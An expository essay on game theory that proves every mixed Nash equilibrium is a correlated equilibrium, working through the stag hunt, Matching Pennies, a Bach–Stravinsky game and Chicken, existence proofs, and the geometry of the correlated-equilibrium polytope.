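# Why every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and what that says about how rational agents should play

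## Games, mixed strategies and the two kinds of equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its best-known idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a broader idea, a mediator or random event gives each player a private recommendation, and each does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, is also a correlated equilibrium. The proof is short, but its implications for how a rational person should play are much less obvious, because the usual justifications for the two ideas are rather different.

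John Nash defined the older idea, Nash equilibrium, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and proved in about a page that one always exists. He developed the theory at length in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Robert Aumann introduced the wider idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974, and derived it from the ordinary theory of individual choice under uncertainty in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

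### Games and payoffs

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An action, which many authors call a "pure strategy", is one definite move. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. The model also covers situations where players respond to each other, as in chess or business, because an action can be a complete plan with a response for every contingency. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits John von Neumann with recognizing in 1928 that a player can choose such a plan before play begins, when there is nothing yet to observe.

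Payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so guilt or the pleasure of winning can count as well as money. When the outcome is uncertain, a player ranks the options by expected payoff, calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. The sizes of the gaps between a player's payoffs therefore matter as well as their order. Nothing here requires comparing one player's payoffs with another's.

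The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with the stag hunt. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep chasing the deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. In each cell, the row hunter's payoff comes first.

| | Deer | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Deer** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

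A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions. For example, a poker player might bluff at random in one hand out of ten. Playing a single action for certain is the special case in which that action has probability 1. In Nash's theory, the players randomise independently, as if each rolled a private die.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against what the others are doing. Suppose the column hunter goes for deer with probability 0.8. The row hunter's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from deer and 1 from hare. Deer is therefore a best reply, and tossing a fair coin to choose between the two is not, because it gives only 1.3.

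A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunters can go for deer, both can go for hare, or each can toss a fair coin to decide. If they toss coins, deer has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 = 1 and hare has a payoff of 1, so neither hunter can do better by switching strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

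The coin-toss equilibrium also illustrates the one fact about mixed equilibria that the proof of the inclusion will need: *every action that a player uses with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium is a best reply to the others' mixed strategies.* The payoff to a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs to its actions, so if one of those actions did worse than another available action, the player could gain by shifting probability to the better one, which is impossible in equilibrium. Nash stated this condition in 1951 and noted that the converse also holds, so a profile in which players use only best replies is an equilibrium.

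A player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so neither hunter has a reason to prefer the coin toss to picking one of the animals.

### Recommendations and correlated equilibrium

A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of one player's actions, while a joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of all the players' actions. When both hunters toss their own coins, each of the four cells in the table has probability ¼. This is a product distribution, meaning that the probability of a cell is the probability of its row times the probability of its column. Knowing what one hunter does therefore doesn't help predict what the other does.

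Now suppose both hunters watch the same coin, and both go for deer on heads and for hare on tails. Each still hunts deer half the time, but the two matching cells have probability ½ each and the mismatches have probability zero. No pair of independent mixed strategies can produce these probabilities.

A recommendation device is a general way to produce joint distributions. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and tells each player only their own part. The mediator cannot enforce the recommendations, and the payoffs depend only on what the players do. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of recommendations under which every player does best by following their own recommendation if the others follow theirs.

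To turn this into a formula, take player *i*, and suppose the mediator recommends action *a*. Write *s* for a combination of actions by everyone else, p(a, s) for the probability that the mediator draws *a* for player *i* and *s* for the others, and u(a, s) for player *i*'s payoff. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*,

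Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the combinations *s*. This is the obedience condition. In words: a player who hears the recommendation *a*, and expects the others to follow theirs, cannot expect more from *b*.

Aumann derives this inequality in two steps. A player who hears *a* should calculate the probability of each *s* given *a* by dividing p(a, s) by the total probability of hearing *a*. The expected payoff from *a* must be at least the expected payoff from *b* under these same probabilities, since switching actions gives the player no new information about the others. Multiplying both sides by the total probability of hearing *a* removes the division and gives the inequality.

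With the shared coin, the sum for a hunter who hears "deer" and considers hare is ½ × (2 − 1) + 0 × (0 − 1) = ½, which is positive. For a hunter who hears "hare" and considers deer, the sum is 0 × (1 − 2) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, also positive. By symmetry the same holds for the other hunter, so the shared coin is a correlated equilibrium.

The recommendation gives each hunter evidence about the other player as well as advice. Before the toss, each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to go for either animal, and at those odds deer and hare are equally good choices. After the toss, a hunter who has heard "deer" knows that the other has heard it too, so deer is clearly better.

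That evidence can also count against obeying. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective on Aumann's 1974 paper, give this game as an example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

A mediator picks one of the three diagonal cells, each with probability ⅓. If the row player has to decide beforehand whether to accept whatever comes up, accepting gives an average payoff of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. Refusing, and choosing one fixed row against a column player who accepts, gives at most 8/3, so the row player does better to commit. But a row player who has not committed, and hears "bottom", can infer that the column player has heard "right". Bottom then gives 2 and top gives 4, so the row player will disobey. In the formula, ⅓ × (2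 − 4) is negative. The distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, which requires obedience to be optimal after each recommendation separately. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept in which players commit before they hear anything, so obedience only has to be optimal on average.

In Aumann's 1974 definition, each player privately observes something about the state of the world, possibly something quite detailed, and then chooses an action without a mediator recommending one. An equilibrium gives each player a rule for choosing an action based on what they observe, such that no player can gain by changing only their own rule. Aumann explained in 1987 that if the players agree on the probabilities of the states, this more general set-up produces the same joint distributions of actions as the version with recommendations.

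Suppose a hunter goes for deer after hearing either a horn or a whistle. If deer is a best choice after each sound, it is also a best choice for a hunter who knows only that one of the two sounded, because the expected gain from switching is a weighted average of two gains, neither of them positive. A mediator could therefore recommend "deer" without saying which sound occurred, and the hunter would still be willing to follow. The converse is immediate, since a recommendation is already a private observation.

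*Two definitions of correlated equilibrium* (Bach and Perea, 2020) shows that the definitions are nonetheless distinct. Forges and Ray explain that they differ in what players believe, and which actions are optimal for them, once they have their information. The horn might make the hunter certain of company, while the whistle leaves the odds even. Hearing only the word "deer" would leave the hunter somewhere in between, with a strict preference for deer that the whistle alone did not justify. This difference does not matter for which patterns of play are possible, but it may matter for what a particular player had reason to think.

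### What it could mean for players to "should" play an equilibrium

Game theorists use equilibrium both normatively, to say what players should do, and descriptively, to say what they actually do. The normative use covers at least three different claims, and an argument for one need not support the others.

One claim is that a person who faces a game and asks what to do should play their part of the Nash equilibrium. This is the hardest claim to defend, because a Nash strategy is a best reply to the others' Nash strategies, and the person may have no idea whether the others will play them. In the stag hunt, a hunter should go for deer only if he thinks the other hunter is at least 50% likely to do the same, and the theory does not provide that probability. Aumann raised this objection even for games with only one equilibrium. Player 1 has reason to play the equilibrium only if he believes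 player 2 will, and the same is true of player 2. Aumann thought many readers would find this circular: "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". The difficulty goes away if each player somehow knows what the others are doing, but Aumann considered that assumption restrictive.

Advice given publicly to all the players at once is easier to defend. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, observe that if such advice were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it, given that the others were following it. They also describe an announcement test, which strategies pass if all the players could announce them simultaneously and nobody would want to reconsider. For mixed strategies, the test applies to the probabilities and not to the actions that result from them. A hunter whose coin has come up "deer", and who learns that the other's has come up "hare", will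 want to reconsider. The obedience condition is a similar test in which the distribution is public and the recommendations are private, and it holds if no player would rather do something other than what was recommended.

Equilibrium can also serve as a standard for criticising choices. Myerson grants that real people are not perfectly rational, but uses equilibrium to evaluate institutions. If the behaviour predicted under a set of rules is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one person could do better if taught to pursue their own interests more effectively, with no change to the rules. A critic who wants to blame the rules should therefore look at how they perform when nobody makes that kind of mistake. The standard is limited because it examines people one at a time. Two hunters who both settle for hare meet it, although both would prefer to have hunted deer together.

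The descriptive reading does not depend on any of this. Holt and Roth point out that a Nash equilibrium can be the resting point of a process in which people gradually adjust to one another or, in biology, one in which the more successful types in a population multiply. Nobody in such a process has to reason about the game. If people in a laboratory fail to play an equilibrium, that is evidence against the description, but it does not show that they chose well.

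For players who choose independently, Myerson is right that a prediction free of individual mistakes must be a Nash equilibrium. But the prediction that both hunters will follow the shared coin is not a Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt, and neither hunter is making a mistake that teaching could correct. If predictions can be joint distributions, the ones free of individual mistakes are the correlated equilibria, and the Nash equilibria are those in which the players act independently. Aumann's argument from rational choice started from doubts about why anyone should play a Nash equilibrium, and it ended by supporting correlated equilibrium, a more general concept that includes every Nash equilibrium.

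## Matching Pennies: the proof that a mixed equilibrium is a correlated one

In Matching Pennies, two players each put down a penny, showing either heads or tails. The row player wins if the pennies match, the column player wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because whoever loses would rather have shown the other side. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability ½. If the column player showed heads with probability even slightly above ½, the row player's best reply would be heads every time, and the column player would then want to show tails. The same reasoning rules out any other bias.

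To turn this equilibrium into recommendations, let a mediator toss two fair coins out of sight and tell each player the result of one of them. Each of the four cells then has probability ¼. A row player who hears "heads" knows that the outcome will be in the top row, but the two cells in that row are equally likely, so the column player's penny is still as likely to show heads as tails. Obeying has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and so does disobeying. The sum in the obedience condition is

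¼ × [1 − (−1)] + ¼ × [(−1) − 1] = 0.

The sums for the other three recommendations are also zero. The condition only requires that no sum be negative, so this is a correlated equilibrium, although each player is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

The mediator needs to toss two coins. If both players heard the result of a single coin, each would still hear "heads" half the time, but a column player who heard it would know that the row player had too, and would switch to tails. The column player's sum is then ½ × [(−1) − 1] = −1. A shared coin worked well in the stag hunt because both players wanted to match.

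### The general proof

For any player *i* in any Nash equilibrium of a finite game, let x(a) be the probability of action *a* in player *i*'s mixed strategy. Let q(s) be the probability that the other players' mixed strategies produce the combination of actions *s*, which is the product of their individual probabilities. The mediator draws each player's recommendation independently from that player's mixed strategy, so the probability of recommending *a* to player *i* and *s* to the others is p(a, s) = x(a) × q(s).

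Now put this into the obedience condition for a recommended action *a* and an alternative *b*:

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

= Σ x(a) × q(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

= x(a) × Σ q(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

= x(a) × [U(a) − U(b)].

The factor x(a) can move outside the sum because it does not depend on what the others do. U(a) is the sum of q(s) × u(a, s), player *i*'s expected payoff from *a* against the others' mixed strategies, and U(b) is the same for *b*.

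If x(a) is zero, the mediator never recommends *a* and the expression is zero. If x(a) is positive, player *i* uses *a* in a Nash equilibrium, so *a* is a best reply to the others' mixed strategies and U(a) is at least as large as U(b). In both cases the expression is not negative. This holds for every player and every pair of actions, so the joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

Some of this is hard to see in Matching Pennies because the game is symmetric, so a game with uneven probabilities is a useful check. *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) uses the standard example of two people who want to go to a concert together but have different favourite composers.

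| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Bach with probability 3/5 and the column player chooses it with probability 2/5. Multiplying gives the mediator's distribution:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 6/25 | 9/25 |
| **Stravinsky** | 4/25 | 6/25 |

If the row player hears "Bach" and considers playing Stravinsky instead, the sum is 6/25 × (3 − 0) + 9/25 × (0 − 2) = 0. If the row player hears "Stravinsky" and considers playing Bach instead, it is 4/25 × (0 − 3) + 6/25 × (2 − 0) = 0. The row player believes the column player has heard "Bach" with probability 6/15 after hearing "Bach", and with probability 4/10 after hearing "Stravinsky". Both equal 2/5, the probability the row player assigned before hearing anything.

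These sums are zero because the row player uses both actions in the equilibrium. Draisma and colleagues give a more general version. If a player may hear either of two recommendations, and both would leave that player with the same belief about the others, obedience requires each action to be at least as good as the other under that belief, so they must be equally good. The inequality is strict when the alternative is an inferior action that the player never uses. For example, if both hunters in the stag hunt go for deer with certainty, the sum for "deer" is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1.

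Another proof needs hardly any algebra. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, defines correlated equilibrium using rules for disobeying. A rule assigns an action to each recommendation a player might hear, such as "show tails whatever the mediator says" or "always do the opposite". In a correlated equilibrium, no such rule raises a player's expected payoff if the others obey. Suppose the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently from that player's Nash equilibrium strategy. Applying a rule to your own recommendation then produces another mixed strategy, still independent of what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium no other mixed strategy gives you a higher expected payoff, so no rule can either. The players could have used private dice instead of the mediator. Aumann makes the same point with roulette wheels, describing mixed strategies as the special case of correlated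 ones in which each player watches a separate wheel.

### The converse, and what "corresponds" means

The converse also holds if the correlated equilibrium is a product distribution. Suppose p(a, s) = x(a) × q(s) for each player, and all the obedience conditions hold. As before, each condition reduces to x(a) × [U(a) − U(b)] ≥ 0. If the mediator sometimes recommends *a*, then x(a) is positive, so we can divide by it to get U(a) ≥ U(b) for every alternative *b*. Every action a player uses is therefore a best reply to the others' mixed strategies. By the condition Nash stated in 1951, the mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

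Nash equilibria are thus exactly the correlated equilibria in which the players' actions are independent. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) define Nash equilibrium this way in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, although historically Nash equilibrium came first. In a game with two players and two actions each, the actions are independent exactly when the product of the probabilities on one diagonal of the table equals the product on the other. The products are equal in the concert game, since 6 × 6 = 9 × 4, but not for the hunters' shared coin, where one is ¼ and the other is zero.

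Each mixed Nash equilibrium corresponds to exactly one joint distribution, found by multiplying the players' mixed strategies. Different Nash equilibria give different distributions, because adding up the probabilities in each row and column recovers the mixed strategies. The distribution does not specify the mechanism, however. In Matching Pennies, a probability of one quarter on each of the four outcomes can describe a mediator who tosses two coins, two players who each toss their own, or two players who do not randomise but cannot predict each other.

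In a mixed Nash equilibrium, hearing your recommendation never changes your beliefs about what the others will do. Draisma and colleagues count the different beliefs about the others that each player's possible recommendations could produce, then add up the counts for all the players. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the total equals the number of players, which means each player has only one possible belief. The two coins in Matching Pennies give a total of two. The hunters' shared coin gives four, because each hunter may end up certain that the other will hunt deer or certain that the other will hunt hare.

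With three or more players, these have to be beliefs about the other players' actions jointly. Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin for Ann and another for Bob, and tells Carol "heads" if the two results match and "tails" if they differ. Carol learns nothing about Ann's or Bob's action individually, but she knows whether the two will match. If her payoff depends on that, she may have a strict reason to obey or disobey. The three recommendations are pairwise independent but not jointly independent, so their distribution is not a product distribution.

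### Why Matching Pennies has no other correlated equilibrium

A game can have many correlated equilibria besides its Nash equilibria, but Matching Pennies has none. Write p(HT) for the probability that the mediator recommends heads to the row player and tails to the column player, and likewise for the other cells. For a row player who hears "heads", the obedience condition is 2 × p(HH) − 2 × p(HT) ≥ 0, or simply p(HH) ≥ p(HT). The four conditions are:

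- The row player obeys "heads" if p(HH) ≥ p(HT).
- The column player obeys "tails" if p(HT) ≥ p(TT).
- The row player obeys "tails" if p(TT) ≥ p(TH).
- The column player obeys "heads" if p(TH) ≥ p(HH).

Together they form a cycle:

p(HH) ≥ p(HT) ≥ p(TT) ≥ p(TH) ≥ p(HH).

The cycle ends where it started, so none of the inequalities can be strict. All four probabilities are equal, and since they add up to 1, each is ¼.

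Even the coarse version of correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to obey before hearing their recommendations, allows only this distribution. Either player can refuse and toss a coin instead, which gives an average payoff of 0 whatever the other player does. Accepting must therefore give each player an average of at least 0. The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so both averages are exactly 0 and the pennies match half the time. Each penny must also show heads half the time, because otherwise the opponent could refuse, choose a fixed side and average more than 0. Together, these requirements again mean that each cell has probability ¼.

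The result does not depend on the payoffs being so neat. Suppose the row player gets 2 instead of 1 when both pennies show heads, and nothing else changes. The row player's conditions become 3 × p(HH) ≥ 2 × p(HT) and 2 × p(TT) ≥ 3 × p(TH), while the column player's stay the same. They still form a cycle:

3 × p(HH) ≥ 2 × p(HT) ≥ 2 × p(TT) ≥ 3 × p(TH) ≥ 3 × p(HH).

So p(HH) and p(TH) are both 1/5, and p(HT) and p(TT) are both 3/10. This is again a product distribution, in which the row player shows heads half the time and the column player 2/5 of the time. Draisma and colleagues cite a general result that a game with only one correlated equilibrium still has only one after any sufficiently small change to its payoffs.

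In Matching Pennies, any argument that rational players will play some correlated equilibrium is also an argument for the Nash equilibrium, because the game has no other correlated equilibrium. This is not true of every game with a single Nash equilibrium. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) presents a four-by-four game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 7, but which also has a correlated equilibrium that gives each an expected payoff of 7.5.

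### Two ways to prove that correlated equilibria exist

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the inclusion implies that it also has a correlated equilibrium. This proof is valid, but it uses more advanced mathematics than it needs. Nash relied on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous functions from a set to itself map at least one point to itself. The obedience conditions are much simpler because they are linear in the mediator's probabilities, meaning that each probability is only multiplied by a constant and added to the rest.

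The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are not linear in this way, because p(a, s) is a product of unknown probabilities. Farina gives a three-player game in which every payoff is a whole number from 0 to 3, yet the probabilities in the only Nash equilibrium involve the square root of 601. If a system of linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients has a solution, it has one in ordinary fractions, so no such system could have that equilibrium as its only solution.

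In *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989), Hart and Schmeidler proved that correlated equilibria exist using linear methods, without Nash's theorem. Nau and McCardle independently found a similar proof and credit Hart and Schmeidler with finding theirs somewhat earlier.

The proof uses a contest between the mediator and a critic. The mediator chooses a joint distribution of recommendations. The critic names a player and a way to disobey, and wins that player's expected gain from disobeying. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution against which the critic can never win anything. It isn't obvious that one exists, since it has to withstand every objection at once. However, von Neumann's minimax theorem, which follows from the theory of linear inequalities, lets us swap the order of moves. If the mediator can keep the critic's expected winnings to at most zero after seeing how the critic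 will randomise between objections, then some single distribution does so against every objection.

Farina (2024), in *Computation of exact equilibria*, works through this argument for coarse correlated equilibrium, where the mediator's reply is especially simple. The critic can only propose that a player ignore the mediator and take a fixed action. Suppose that when the critic targets the row player in Matching Pennies, it proposes heads three times as often as tails. The mediator then recommends heads to the row player with probability ¾, independently of its recommendation to the column player. The proposal and the recommendation have the same distribution, and both are independent of the column player's action, so they have the same expected payoff and the critic wins nothing on average.

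Copying is not enough for a full correlated equilibrium, because the critic can make the objection depend on the recommendation. Suppose the critic moves the row player from heads to tails in 30% of the cases where the mediator recommends heads, and from tails to heads in 10% of the cases where the mediator recommends tails. Nau and McCardle have the mediator look for probabilities at which these movements cancel out. Here those are ¼ for heads and ¾ for tails. The critic then moves ¼ × 0.3 = 0.075 of the probability from heads to tails, and ¾ × 0.1 = 0.075 from tails to heads. The row player shows heads as often as before, so the changes don't affect the expected payoff, whatever the column player is doing.

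Such a balance always exists, however many actions there are. The critic's plan defines a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, in which as much probability flows into each state as out of it. Nau and McCardle acknowledge that this distribution is also a fixed point, but the function is linear, so proving that it exists requires a far weaker result than the one Nash needed.

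Nau and McCardle present the mathematics as a theory of betting. An outside observer offers the players bets, and a player who chooses an action is assumed to be willing to give up the payoff of any other action in exchange for the payoff of the chosen one. An outcome is "jointly coherent" if the observer cannot set stakes that make money from the players at that outcome without losing money at any other. The Markov chain argument implies that at least one outcome is jointly coherent. Informally, it cannot be true that whatever the players do, some of them should have done something else. Nau and McCardle then prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability.

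This argument does not prove Nash's theorem, even though the mediator always replies to the critic with independent recommendations. Each reply is designed for one particular plan of the critic's. The distribution that works against every plan is an average of such replies, and an average of product distributions is usually not a product distribution. For example, the hunters' shared coin is an average of "both hunt deer" and "both hunt hare".

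The direct approach also covers more games than the inclusion does. Hart and Schmeidler extend their result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

### Aumann's secret and objective events

In the proof of the inclusion, the mediator designs a new device for each equilibrium. Forges and Ray point out that Aumann instead started, in 1974, with a single collection of events in the world, such as horse races and elections, and allowed the players to disagree about their probabilities.

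Aumann called an event secret to a player if that player can observe it and it is independent of everything the other players know, even if they pool their information. He called an event objective if all the players give it the same probability. He showed that a game's Nash equilibrium payoffs are exactly those the players can reach in equilibrium when each relies only on events that are both secret and objective.

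Matching Pennies illustrates why he needed both requirements. Suppose the row player shows heads if a certain horse wins and tails otherwise. If the column player can see the race, the event is not secret, and the column player will show the opposite side and win every time. Suppose instead that only the row player sees the race, but the row player thinks the horse has an even chance of winning and the column player thinks its chance is ⅔. The event is then secret but not objective. The column player expects heads two times out of three and will always show tails, so half-and-half play is no longer an equilibrium, even though the row player believes heads and tails are equally likely.

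Since Aumann fixed the events in advance, he also had to assume that there were enough of them. If each player has only a fair coin to toss, they can play the equilibrium of Matching Pennies but not the mixed equilibrium of the concert game, which requires a probability of 2/5. No fixed number of fair tosses gives exactly that probability. Greinecker (2023), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies Revisited*, explains that Aumann's central assumption guarantees enough events whose probabilities the players agree on, even if they disagree about many others.

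## Chicken: recommendations players would follow, and how many there are

In Matching Pennies, only one set of recommendations is worth following. In Chicken there are infinitely many. Two drivers head straight towards each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves and disastrous if the other driver doesn't. Aumann uses these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
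|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver prefers to go straight if they expect the other to swerve, getting 7 instead of 6, and to swerve if they expect the other to go straight, getting 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises, each with one driver swerving and the other going straight. It also has a third, in which both randomise. Each driver would like to be the one who goes straight, and nothing in the table favours either of them.

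### Advice that everybody knows

A common argument for Nash equilibrium starts from the assumption that a correct theory of rational play exists and that all the players know it. If the theory recommended that both drivers swerve, each would expect the other to swerve and would go straight instead. For all the players to follow the theory, its recommendations have to form a Nash equilibrium.

Nash made this argument in a section of his 1950 doctoral thesis that he left out of the published version, as Giocoli recounts in *Nash Equilibrium* (2004). He reasoned that a rational prediction of rational play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. Nash called this interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one, since players can deduce the prediction only if they know the full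 structure of the game. Luce and Raiffa gave the same interpretation in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, and according to Giocoli it soon became the usual explanation of Nash equilibrium.

Nash's own conclusion was more limited than the later versions. His principles led him to what he called a solution, which exists only if a game's equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the players can each take their part from a different equilibrium and still end up in equilibrium. Chicken has no such solution, because if each driver plays their part of the equilibrium they like best, both go straight and crash. So the thesis argument, as he stated it, gives no rational prediction for Chicken.

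Later authors applied the argument more widely. In *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), van Damme assumes that a satisfactory theory of rational behaviour exists. He concludes that if the players act independently and the theory gives each of them a single strategy, it must prescribe a Nash equilibrium in every game. Myerson uses similar reasoning to claim that a prediction free of individual mistakes must be a Nash equilibrium, but acknowledges that this makes equilibrium only a necessary condition for rational behaviour.

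Van Damme's two conditions are partly about what an adviser can do. If the adviser has to announce a definite action for each driver, only two announcements meet the conditions, one for each equilibrium in definite actions. If the adviser can also announce probabilities and leave the drivers to randomise privately, the mixed equilibrium meets them too. If the adviser can toss a coin in public to decide which of these three equilibria to announce, every lottery over the three meets them, because the drivers always receive advice that is itself a Nash equilibrium.

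If the adviser instead gives each driver a private recommendation, like the mediator in Matching Pennies, the drivers will follow the advice only if it meets the obedience condition. The advice schemes that meet it are the correlated equilibria. Van Damme describes this version with an impartial mediator and calls the resulting recommendations "self-enforcing", as he does Nash equilibria.

The original argument applies equally to public advice and to private, random advice. The worry was that people who knew the theory would have a reason to depart from it, and nobody has such a reason in a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium passes this more permissive test because it is also a correlated equilibrium, but many other patterns of play pass it too.

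### Five pieces of advice for two drivers

If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving has an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, and going straight has an expected payoff of 7q. In the mixed equilibrium these payoffs are equal, so each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Each then has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

A public coin toss between the two pure equilibria avoids crashes. Each driver gets 2 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4.5, and would do worse by disobeying, whichever way the coin lands. But this average is slightly lower than in the mixed equilibrium, because the drivers' payoffs always add up to 9 under the coin toss, whereas in the mixed equilibrium both drivers swerve four times in nine and get 12 between them.

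Aumann's own example does better than either. A mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability ⅓, and tells each driver only their own action. A driver who hears "straight" knows the other has heard "swerve", and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and going straight gives ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does strictly better by obeying, whichever recommendation they hear, and their average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

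The mediator's device gives the two drivers an average total payoff of 10, which no public lottery over Nash equilibria can match. Their payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one, so a lottery over the three can average at most 28/3. The improvement depends on each driver hearing only their own recommendation. If the mediator announced "both swerve" aloud, each driver would go straight. A driver who hears only "swerve" knows the other may have been told to go straight, and that risk is large enough to make swerving worthwhile.

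How much better could a mediator do? Consider devices that treat the two drivers alike. Let *a* be the probability that both swerve, *b* the probability of each of the two cells in which only one swerves, and *c* the probability of a crash, so that a + 2b + c = 1. The obedience conditions are:

- For "swerve", a × (6 − 7) + b × (2 − 0) ≥ 0, so *a* can be at most 2b.
- For "straight", b × (7 − 6) + c × (0 − 2) ≥ 0, so *c* can be at most b/2.

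Each driver's expected payoff is 6a + 2b + 7b = 6a + 9b. The best device never recommends a crash and makes *a* as large as the first condition allows, so a = ½ and b = ¼, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. A driver told to swerve then believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, which makes the two actions equally good. If *a* were any larger, that driver would do better to ignore the recommendation.

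Treating the drivers differently cannot raise their total payoff above 10.5, the limit for symmetric correlated equilibria of Chicken. Swapping the drivers' roles in any correlated equilibrium gives another with the same total. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two gives a symmetric correlated equilibrium, and the total is still the same.

The worst symmetric device never tells both drivers to swerve and recommends a crash as often as the second condition allows, so a = 0, b = 2/5 and c = 1/5. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other will go straight, so obeying yields 2 and disobeying yields 0. A driver who hears "straight" believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying have the same expected payoff. Each driver gets ⅖ × 2 + ⅖ × 7 = 3.6 on average. Two rational drivers who understand this device perfectly can still follow it, and crash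 one time in five, because neither could do better by disobeying alone.

| Recommendations | Both swerve | Only row swerves | Only column swerves | Crash | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin toss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Aumann's device | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric device | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 |
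| Worst symmetric device | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6 |

Under the best device, drivers who hear "swerve" are indifferent between swerving and going straight. A mediator who wants a stronger incentive to obey can use the best device two-thirds of the time and the public coin toss the rest, without revealing which is in use. The result is exactly Aumann's device. It lowers each driver's average payoff by a quarter of a point, but both drivers then strictly prefer to follow every recommendation.

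### The shape of the set

A joint distribution for Chicken assigns a probability to each of four outcomes. Any three of these probabilities determine the fourth, so each distribution can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The distributions form a tetrahedron, and at each corner one outcome has probability 1. Each obedience condition cuts off part of the tetrahedron along a plane, and the points that remain are the correlated equilibria. They form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, so every point on the line segment between two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

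In Chicken, the correlated equilibria form a solid with five corners. Three are the Nash equilibria, and the other two are the best and worst symmetric devices. The public lotteries over Nash equilibria form a triangle that cuts through the solid, with the best device on one side and the worst on the other. If you picked a point uniformly at random from the tetrahedron of all joint distributions, the probability that it was a correlated equilibrium would be 13/90, or about 14%. The probability that it was a Nash equilibrium, or even a public lottery over Nash equilibria, would be zero, because the triangle has no thickness.

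The Nash equilibria of Chicken lie on the surface of the solid, and Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004) proved in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* that Nash equilibria always lie on the boundary of the polytope. If a player with at least two actions leaves one unused, every cell containing that action has probability zero, the lowest possible value. If the player uses all of them, the player's obedience sums are exactly zero, as in Matching Pennies. Either way, at least one of the inequalities that define the polytope holds with equality, so the equilibrium is on the boundary.

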